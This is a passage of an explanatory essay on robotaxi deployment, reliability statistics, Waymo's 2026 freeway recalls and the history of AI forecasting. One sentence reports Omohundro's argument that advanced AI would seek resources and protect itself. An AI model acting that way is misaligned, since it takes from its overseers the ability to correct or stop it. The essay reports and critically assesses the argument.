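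Tesla is the main American rival. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists eight cities where Tesla had robotaxis in November 2026, all in Texas and Florida, where there are fewer regulatory obstacles. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its taxis still have supervising drivers. The newest of the eight cities is Fort Worth, where Tesla opened a zone of roughly 145 square miles on November 2 (CultureMap Fort Worth, *Driverless Tesla Robotaxis are now cruising on Fort Worth streets*, 2026).

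In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not make clear whether the figure includes supervised driving. It probably does, since TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* had put the unsupervised total at one million in September. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August. Its first 10 million miles on public roads took ten years, and the next 10 million took one.

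A third American service, Amazon's Zoox, was giving free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco at the start of 2026.

China has driverless services of a comparable size. Baidu, which runs the largest, reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also carry passengers in driverless cars in several Chinese cities.

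### The companies that gave up

In 2019 Uber wanted its safety drivers to intervene only once every 13 miles, and Brooks noted that its cars fell far short of even that target. Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020 to Aurora, which Chris Urmson had co-founded after leaving Google. Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022.

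Cruise, owned by General Motors, got much further. According to Brooks, it was the first company with a regular service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. In 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and a Cruise car then dragged her for tens of feet. Cruise was not entirely open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service late that year and disbanded it in December 2024.

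A history that runs straight from Stanley to Waymo leaves out these companies. They had money and experienced engineers, and some had cars on public roads, but their owners stopped funding them. Alphabet kept funding Waymo. If it had also stopped in 2022, driverless taxis would have arrived later in the United States, and nobody could have predicted the delay from a graph of how well the cars drove. At the start of 2026, Brooks still thought that the whole American effort would stop if Waymo and Zoox both failed. Tesla's expansion since then makes that less likely.

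Uber has kept a part in the business by supplying customers to other companies' cars, such as Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta.

### Was everyone wrong?

In 2018, Brooks forecast that no driverless taxi service would cover ten major cities before 2025, and he recalls that many readers found him very pessimistic at the time. He writes that people now generally accept that self-driving is much harder than everyone believed, though he was an exception himself.

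Christiano remembers the mood of 2016 differently. Almost everyone he talked to thought that even a 50 percent chance of driverless cars in ten cities by 2023 was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. He described these conversations seven years later, and they were with people he happened to know, so they are weaker evidence than a survey. But he also found a dozen people to bet against driverless cars reaching ten cities in time, which would have been hard if everyone had expected it.

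Both accounts could be accurate, because they concern different groups. Brooks's chart covers executives, who had cars to sell and investors to impress, while Christiano was talking to engineers and academics, who mostly had no reason to announce a date.

The size of the investments does not show how likely investors thought success was, either. If a project has a 10 percent chance of being worth $30 billion, an investor can sensibly put $1 billion into it while thinking the money will probably be lost. Christiano makes this point about the high valuations of driverless-car companies, which many people take as proof of wild optimism.

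Cautious forecasts also lose their details when people repeat them. In 2019 Urmson said that driverless cars would be integrated onto the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years", and Brooks presented this as a sobering admission from a man who had once hoped for 2020. A reader replied with longer quotations from the same period. In one, Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years, then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years, and small services did open within the five years. In another, he expected tens of thousands of vehicles on the road in five years, which was far too many.

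Brooks answered that the 30 to 50 years referred to cars that can drive anywhere, not to a service in a limited area. He may be right about what Urmson meant. If so, the long and short forecasts are about different kinds of car, and Waymo's 14 cities are evidence only about the short one.

Brooks listed executives' predictions, but nobody seems to have kept a similar list of what engineers expected in 2016. The claim that the whole field was overconfident therefore rests mostly on what people quoted in headlines said.

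## Why is one successful drive weak evidence of reliable driving?

An unreliable car will sometimes finish a long drive without failing. One successful drive is therefore strong evidence of reliability only if an unreliable car would have been unlikely to complete it, which depends mostly on how long the drive was.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose a car is equally likely to fail in every mile and goes m miles between failures on average. A failure is anything that would end the run or make a person take over. The chance of getting through one mile is 1 − 1/m, so the chance of getting through d miles is (1 − 1/m)^d. When m is large, that is almost exactly e^(−d/m).

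If a car has an even chance of finishing the 132-mile desert race, then e^(−132/m) = 0.5, where m is its average distance between failures. That makes m equal to 132/ln 2, or about 190 miles. Nobody would run a taxi service with cars that failed that often, even though they would finish the race half the time.

The same formula gives the lowest reliability reasonably compatible with a clean run. If m were only d/3, the chance of a clean run would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent, and it would be lower for any smaller m. So one clean run of d miles supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that m is more than d/3. (A method with 95 percent confidence leads to a false claim at most one time in twenty.) At that confidence level, Stanley's win in 2005 supports an m above 44 miles, and David Moss's 2,732-mile crossing in a supervised Tesla supports an m above about 910 miles. Both cars may have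 been much more reliable than that, but a single run can't establish it.

Stanley's test log ended with 418 failure-free miles, which implies a higher m, above 139 miles. A car with an m of 139 miles would have finished the race about 39 percent of the time.

| Average miles between failures | Chance of a clean 132 miles | Chance of a clean 2,732 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 5% | Practically zero |
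| 190 | 50% | Less than 1 in a million |
| 910 | 86% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 99.6% | 91% |
| 300,000 | 99.96% | 99% |

If a failure means a police-reported crash, the average American driver belongs in the last row. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 in the notes to its safety data. About 10.5 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one vehicle for every 304,000 miles. Deaths are far rarer. In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads, or about one for every 84 million miles.

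As the last two rows show, a car that crashes ten times as often as people do still has a 91 percent chance of crossing the country without a crash. If someone initially thought a car was equally likely to be that bad or as good as the average person, one clean crossing should raise their probability that it is as good as the average person from 50 percent to only 52 percent. The crossing does rule out much worse cars, since one that failed every 300 miles would have about one chance in 9,000 of getting across.

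*Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention*, a newsletter post about Moss's trip, makes the same point without the formula, suggesting that perhaps nothing unusual, such as a child running into the road, happened on the way. Moss later reached 10,000 consecutive miles without an intervention, which raises the lower limit on m to about 3,300 miles.

The number of interventions is a poor guide to how often a car would crash if left alone. A car that needs an intervention every 910 miles would probably crash much less often than that.

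### How many miles would be enough?

Road deaths are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. In 2013, the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher.

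Their formula is the one above in a different form. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the number of miles needed for a confidence level C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

People drove about 92 million miles per death. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death, about three times that distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. When Kalra and Paddock made this calculation, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in total.

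The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If their death rate were 20 percent below the human one, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. For a 5 percent improvement, the test would need 215 billion miles.

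Less serious failures are easier to measure because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock put the minimum at 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. The crash figure is arguably too high because they divided the number of crashes by the miles that all vehicles drove. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle crashes more often than that rate implies. Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes, as Waymo prefers, lowers the minimum to about 900,000 miles, which is still more than 300 crash-free crossings of the United States in a row.

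Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them, and would also need simulations, other kinds of testing and small pilot services.

One objection is that the calculation starts from complete ignorance about the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who reworked the problem with colleagues argues that nobody would build such a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The researcher and colleagues therefore ask how much the driving adds to the developers' existing confidence. This approach is more realistic, and developers with good grounds for confidence would need fewer miles of driving. But their earlier confidence has to be justified in some other way, and an enthusiastic company may have too much of it. The researcher still finds the simple calculation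 useful, because people keep claiming great safety after far too little driving.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for failed attempts that nobody heard about. Suppose twenty owners set out across the country in similar cars and only one finishes without an intervention. The best estimate of each car's chance is then 1 in 20, which makes m about 910 miles. Someone who knew of only the successful attempt would have taken that as the lowest plausible value. There seems to be no public count of failed attempts to cross the country this way.

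Failure rates also depend on where the car is. A car might fail on average once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 100 miles on city streets. On a cross-country drive with 2,700 freeway miles and 32 city miles, the expected number of failures is 0.27 + 0.32 = 0.59, so the car has a 55 percent chance of finishing without one. Over the same distance on city streets alone, it would fail about 27 times. A long road trip includes a lot of freeway driving, and the driver can choose the route and what weather to drive in.

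Rare situations cause a different problem, because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose 10,000 kinds of rare situation would each make a certain car fail, and the car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It will fail about every 1,000 miles. If its engineers test it for a million miles, they will see about a thousand failures. Even if they fix every kind they see, they will have fixed only about 950 of the 10,000, and the car will still fail about every 1,100 miles. Real situations are not all equally rare, so the first fixes usually help more than in this example and later ones help less.

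The formula also assumes that the car stays the same throughout. Developers update the software every few weeks or months, and miles driven with an old version are evidence about the new one only if the update made nothing worse.

### Construction zones, sixteen years later

In *Toward Robotic Cars* (2010), Thrun listed problems that the technology of the DARPA contests could not fully handle, including changes to roads. Authorities build new roads and move lanes, and construction crews block lanes and redirect traffic. A car must react properly to such events even though they are rare.

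He also wrote that every part of a robotic car, from the sensors to the software, had to become orders of magnitude more reliable before the car could match a person. The numbers above support him. Getting from 139 miles between failures, the most that Stanley's log could establish, to the 304,000 miles that people drive between reported crashes is a factor of about 2,200. (The comparison is rough, since the log counted the times a person had to take over.)

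Waymo's cars were still having trouble with construction zones in November 2026. On November 9, three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return.

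Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them to the public for only a year, although its cars had driven on California's freeways for years before that.

The company also issued two recalls, which cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filing on closed lanes lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. None involved an injury or a collision. Waymo had no permanent fix by the end of November, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

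The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software by November 6.

Eleven closed-lane incidents in forty days works out to less than one per million miles, since Waymo's cars had been driving about 11 million miles a month in California alone. Most of those miles were probably on city streets. Even if only a tenth were on freeways, that would be one incident in about 130,000 freeway miles, or nearly fifty coast-to-coast drives. A person who tested the car by crossing the country once would almost certainly have missed the fault.

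Waymo already knew about this problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, issued after cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. California's regulator acted in November because the incursions continued despite corrective measures. Waymo's cars have also passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Federal investigators are examining why, and Claims Journal notes that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed a remedy. My imaginary example of the 10,000 rare situations was therefore optimistic in assuming that engineers fixed every fault they saw.

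Three cars entering the same closure also breaks the formula's assumption that failures happen independently. A human driver's faults are limited to that driver, but every car in a fleet can have the same fault because they all run the same software. A fix can also reach the whole fleet as quickly as a fault can.

### How safe are Waymo's cars within their zones?

Waymo has a good safety record on ordinary city streets, over far more miles than any test drive. The company's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or one every 265,000 miles. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes that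 killed or seriously injured someone.

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that federal rules require it to file, and includes them regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage data from the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

It also raises the figure for human drivers, because people don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. This correction favors Waymo but accounts for little of the result. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

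Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers. It still can't adjust for some differences, such as the time of day. It also compares its cars with all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

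The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, checked the record separately. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used crash reports that several companies had filed between 2021 and 2024, and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

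The IIHS results varied a lot between cities. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where it had driven too little for a reliable comparison. Waymo's own analysis finds 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and count different crashes, but the size of the advantage clearly depends on which crashes are counted. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found 81 percent fewer, very close to Waymo's own figure.

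The IIHS study uses mileage figures from Waymo, so it is not fully independent. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so researchers can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo had no driverless service on freeways in those years, and freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Its cars also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo seems to have a good answer to the second point, which is that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 percent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

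Neither study shows whether the cars kill fewer people. Waymo must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in the summer of 2026, but that was the minimum for a fleet with no deaths. The company doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. Instead, it offers a simulation that put its software in place of human drivers in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Kalra and Paddock recommended this kind of evidence, though a simulation can include only situations that somebody has thought to reconstruct.

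All these figures measure a whole service, not just the driving software. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveat that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo chooses those roads and can withdraw from them when something goes wrong, as it did in November. The crash rates therefore don't show how the same car would do in a town it had no map of, or in heavy snow, which is rare in the cities in the data.

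A Waymo car can also contact the company's staff for more information when it can't interpret a situation. Waymo calls this remote assistance. It differs from remote driving, in which a person controls the car from a distance. According to the Tesla newsletter post, a Waymo may stop and request help, but no person has to watch it continuously to keep it safe.

Waymo's cars in California go about 200 miles between stops that need remote help. If every such stop counted as a failure, they would be barely more reliable than the imaginary car with an even chance of finishing the desert race. If only injury crashes count, they go 1.5 million miles between failures. The gap is so large partly because a car that needs help on a city street can usually stop and wait for it. Stopping is much more dangerous on a freeway. Thrun expected robotic cars to take over on highways first, because he thought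 these were by far the easiest roads for them, and to work as taxis later, but Waymo did the reverse.

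## How did earlier forecasts of machine intelligence go wrong?

Forecasts of machine intelligence have a longer record than forecasts of driverless cars. On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech he had written with Allen Newell, another pioneer of artificial intelligence, which was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

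Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence Simon offered. One program had learned to tell the letter O from A, another found proofs in logic, and another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer. One computer played a fair game of checkers, several could play chess at a basic level, and one at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon admitted that such programs were still very few, but he thought research was moving so fast that in a "visible future" machines would handle every kind of problem people do.

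The chess forecast came true after 39 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper published by RAND, that Newell, Simon and a colleague wrote their own chess program in 1958 and announced that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was still needed. Two years later, a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves.

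| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | What machines could do then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion by 1967 | Play by the rules, badly | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1960 | Herbert Gelernter | Machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 | Prove theorems from school geometry | They did not |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do by 1980 | Prove theorems in logic, solve puzzles | They were not, and much physical work is still beyond them |
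| 1962 | I. J. Good | A machine will set off an explosion of discovery in 1978 | Play checkers well | None did |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | People will have substantially solved artificial intelligence within a generation | Play games, solve algebra problems, handle some ordinary language | They had not by the late 1990s |

Simon made his forecast about "any work" in 1960, though it is often dated to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced famous AI forecasts to their original texts for a research funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, found a qualification in the same passage. Simon expected people to keep some jobs through comparative advantage. Even if machines can do everything, it makes economic sense to leave people the work where the machines' lead is smallest. His examples included operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon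 was predicting human-level AI. But the qualification concerns who would do the work, and Simon's unqualified claim about what machines would be able to do was wrong.

Good, a British mathematician, repeatedly changed his forecast. In 1959 he expected a useful artificial brain in about 20 years. In 1962 he guessed 1978, 16 years away. In 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, was more likely than not before 2000. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, 24 years away. He based his 1962 forecast more on evolution than on any recent program. Only about a million of the billions of years of evolution behind a human baby were in human form, so he thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought getting from there to a baby would mostly take money.

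### The forecast Minsky denied

The best-known forecast attributed to Minsky, who helped found the field, comes from a Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*. In it, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Other researchers told Darrach that this was wishful, and many said 15 years instead. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up".

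There are good reasons to believe Minsky's denial. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". His article opens with the robot hunting through an office corridor for a block, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. But Minsky's account of his own views is hard to check. He remembered agreeing with a colleague that an intelligent machine might take from four to 400 years, and Muehlhauser could find no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, still lists the quotation as a failed forecast without mentioning the denial.

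The famous quotations are also a poor guide to what the field believed. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a survey about when computers would reach adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent expected this within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent in more than 50 years. The largest group was right, since no computer had reached that level by 2022.

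Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, can be quoted in support of both optimism and caution about machine intelligence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his 1961 forecast, in which he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. The same year, he told a panel that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success", and that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a new type of computer.

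### The first-step fallacy

Machine translation researchers quickly built mechanical dictionaries that swapped the words of one language for those of another, and many felt that a working translator was close. In a 1960 report that Dreyfus quotes, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who studied machine translation, objected that they had solved many problems but only the simplest ones, and that the few that remained were very hard. He called this kind of optimism the first-step fallacy.

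Dreyfus saw the same pattern in game playing and problem solving, where early successes were followed by large claims and then little further progress. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, a man who climbed a tree would have made progress toward reaching the moon. In a later version, which Mitchell credits to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, the climber is a monkey. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) traced the error to the phrase "first step", because anyone who uses it assumes that a last step will follow.

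In the same report, Bar-Hillel himself passed on an optimistic estimate that a reliable machine for reading print was about five years away. Dreyfus noted that five years later the moon project was well under way, but nobody had a versatile print reader.

### Which first steps led to the goal?

Some first steps do lead to the goal, so the comparison with the tree can't show whether progress in a particular case will get there. Dreyfus recognised two ways for progress to stall. The path might be continuous but get steadily harder, as when an object approaches the speed of light, or it might end, as it does at the top of a tree.

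Chess was the first kind. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) has to examine about 35^d positions. Each further half-move multiplies the work by 35. If computing power doubles every two years, a 35-fold increase takes about ten years (log₂ 35, or about 5.1 doublings). A standard shortcut skips lines of play that can't affect the decision. At best it reduces the factor to about √35, or 6, and the wait to about five years. Forty years of doubling therefore adds around eight half-moves, and together with special hardware and better rules for judging positions, that was enough to beat Kasparov. The programs of the 1950s were early steps toward a chess champion, but Simon and Newell badly misjudged how long the rest would take.

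Machine translation was the second kind. The right word often depends on the rest of the sentence or its topic, so adding entries to a dictionary doesn't help. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on the problem by the mid-1960s, and the government cancelled its funding after a damning report in 1966. Computers now translate well using neural networks rather than larger dictionaries. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers.

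The perceptron, a simple early neural network, was a real first step, but for decades most researchers had good reason to think it was another dead end. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that such simple networks could solve only very limited problems, and funding dried up. Networks with many layers later overcame those limits.

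A forecaster at the time can at least check whether the remaining failures become rarer as people add computing power or data. If they do, the method probably still leads toward the goal. If one kind of failure persists whatever people add, as errors of context did in translation, the method probably needs replacing. This check can't reveal a limit nobody has reached yet, because failures can keep getting rarer until the method reaches it.

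Forecasts also depend on which goal people have in mind. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that understanding the essence of great chess would take them to the core of human intellect. Their chess programs led to Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

### Where Dreyfus went wrong

Dreyfus made forecasts too, and several were as wrong as Simon's. He thought digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal tasks such as logic and checkers. He expected them to make little progress with chess and Go, and none with everyday activities such as understanding natural language or recognising distorted patterns.

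He argued that in language, words and their context determine each other's meaning. People cope by leaving meanings vague until a decision depends on them. He thought a computer has to make everything explicit, so it couldn't settle the meaning of any word without first settling the others. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that nobody could do anything directly toward building intelligent machines.

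Computers beat the world's best players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and language models now cope with ambiguous everyday language on digital hardware, without the explicit definitions Dreyfus thought they would need. He had quoted Shannon's suggestion of a computer whose individual components would not have simple, easily described functions, which is a fair description of a neural network. So he was right that the programs of his day lacked something, but wrong that digital computers could not supply it. Muehlhauser defends him by arguing that "digital computer" often meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. That reading fits much of the paper, but Dreyfus also wrote that machines able to deal with the informal world would have to be "non-digital automata".

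Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, made fun of another of Dreyfus's claims in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). According to Papert, Dreyfus argued that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have since done.

Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) rejects this reinterpretation because his 1965 paper so strongly suggests a limit to what AI could achieve. In 2012 Dreyfus still saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI, although the neural networks behind today's systems were already improving quickly.

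### Ninety-five dated predictions

Forecasts become famous partly because they fail, so the famous ones can't show how forecasters do in general. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, made between 1950 and 2012. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, had found them by searching the online literature. Of these predictions, 95 gave a timeline, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single median date for human-level AI.

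More than a third of the predicted dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This pattern held for experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed. Predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years, and they had not converged over time. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence that experts' predictions differed from other people's, with spreads of 26 and 27 years.

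The comparison of spreads is weaker evidence than it seems, because two groups' predictions can be equally scattered even if one group's dates are decades later than the other's. Also, nobody could measure the accuracy of predictions whose dates had not yet arrived. But there is good reason to expect little from experts here. Armstrong and colleagues cite research showing that expert judgement is best when people get quick feedback on their mistakes, as weather forecasters do, whereas someone who predicts AI in 20 years gets no feedback for most of their career.

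Muehlhauser objects that the collection may be badly biased. In a version with 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by one writer, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Researchers with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. People who expect AI in 80 years also have less reason to publish a date than people who expect it in 20, so published forecasts would cluster somewhat even if everyone's judgement were sound.

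The clustering doesn't show that the later forecasts are wrong either. Anyone who told Kruel in 2011 or 2012 that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2026 and 2037. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell listed this among the field's optimistic predictions, but it may turn out to be only a few years early.

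### Could anyone have known at the time?

Armstrong and colleagues also examined five well-known predictions in detail, trying to judge each by what people knew when it was made. They first restated each prediction as a claim that could turn out false, then looked for hidden assumptions and asked what the forecaster was relying on, such as a model, a trend or personal judgement. For trends, they also proposed asking whether the trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently.

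The earliest case was the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name. Its organisers, who included Minsky and Shannon, thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. They were the best experts available, and Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal careful and well thought out. The organisers had often made progress on complicated problems by starting with simple models, and they assumed the same approach would work for intelligence. Their prediction was plausible but badly wrong. Dreyfus, who had no training in computing, made much better predictions in 1965, though readers then had little reason to trust him over the experts.

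Armstrong and colleagues checked the forecasts for 2009 that Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain, had published in a 1999 book. Nine volunteers worked through 172 statements in random order and made 531 assessments. They judged the statement true or weakly true in 228 assessments, about 43 percent, and false or weakly false in 245, and could not classify it in the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive for such specific claims, but reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself had credited him with 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of steadily improving computers deserved more trust than his judgement.

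The other two cases included no dates. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could answer questions in Chinese without understanding them. Armstrong and colleagues took this to imply a forecast that AI based on manipulating labelled symbols would fail, and researchers did largely abandon that approach. Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would seek resources and protect itself. Armstrong and colleagues accepted this as a warning of what could happen, but thought he had not shown that it must happen.

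They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can predict fairly well when more money and labour will achieve a goal, but not when someone will have a new idea. As an example of a problem requiring insight, they asked how anyone could predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Language models have since blurred the distinction, because they now solve research problems in mathematics. If computers can help supply the insights, people may be able to get some of them by paying for more computing.

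### Mitchell and Brooks after language models

In 2021, Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blamed the field's repeated disappointments on four fallacies. She was writing just before language models became widely used, so her examples can now be checked.

The first is the belief that narrow abilities lie on a continuum with general intelligence, which Dreyfus had also criticized. Her examples of supposed first steps included Deep Blue and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Deep Blue led to little outside chess. GPT-3's successors, which use the same basic approach with far more computing and further training, write software, translate and solve research problems in mathematics. On that evidence, GPT-3 was a real step toward general intelligence. Mitchell had allowed for this possibility. She described it as an open question whether larger networks and more data would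 be enough for understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

Her second fallacy is assuming that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. She pointed out that people make sense of what they see, hold conversations and walk down crowded sidewalks without much thought. Machines now converse fluently, but moving among people and obstacles is still hard for them, as Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows. Simon partly anticipated this in 1960, when he expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings.

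The third is the use of flattering names, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. A programmer who labels code "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands, so McDermott recommended calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it does. Mitchell applied this to tests of "reading comprehension", on which machines had beaten people, sometimes by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions without learning the skill. This objection still applies to language models, because a high score shows only that a system can do what the test measures.

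The fourth fallacy Mitchell identified is that intelligence is all in the brain. She cited evidence from psychology and neuroscience that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, and doubted that anyone could separate intelligence from them. Language models have challenged this argument the most, since they have no bodies and learned mostly from text. A defender could reply that people with bodies wrote the text, but that would concede that a machine can achieve a lot by learning from other people's experience.

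In 2017, Rodney Brooks, whose driverless-car forecasts were better than most, listed seven errors in AI forecasting. The most relevant is confusing performance with competence. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one. Brooks (2017) pointed out that the image-labelling programs of the time had none of this knowledge. He added that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class.

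Both examples are out of date. A single model can now label the photograph and answer the questions, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The error is still possible, because a system can solve a very hard problem and then fail at something a person would find trivial. But observers can no longer safely assume, as they could in 2017, that a machine's competence is as narrow as its latest success.

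Brooks also warned against "exponentialism", the habit of assuming that every rapid improvement will continue. His example was the storage on a $400 iPod, which doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Had the doubling continued, a 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone that year held 256, because customers who could already carry all their music had stopped demanding more. He thought AI progress followed no exponential law and came instead from isolated breakthroughs, such as deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), and that more might follow. The capable language models that have since appeared are compatible with that view, even though they undermined his examples.

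The last error on Brooks's list is expecting new technology to spread quickly. He had seen factories still running Windows software from 1990 and predicted that self-driving cars would take decades to spread. He made an exception for software that companies run online, which they can update almost hourly at almost no cost. Language models reach most of their users this way.

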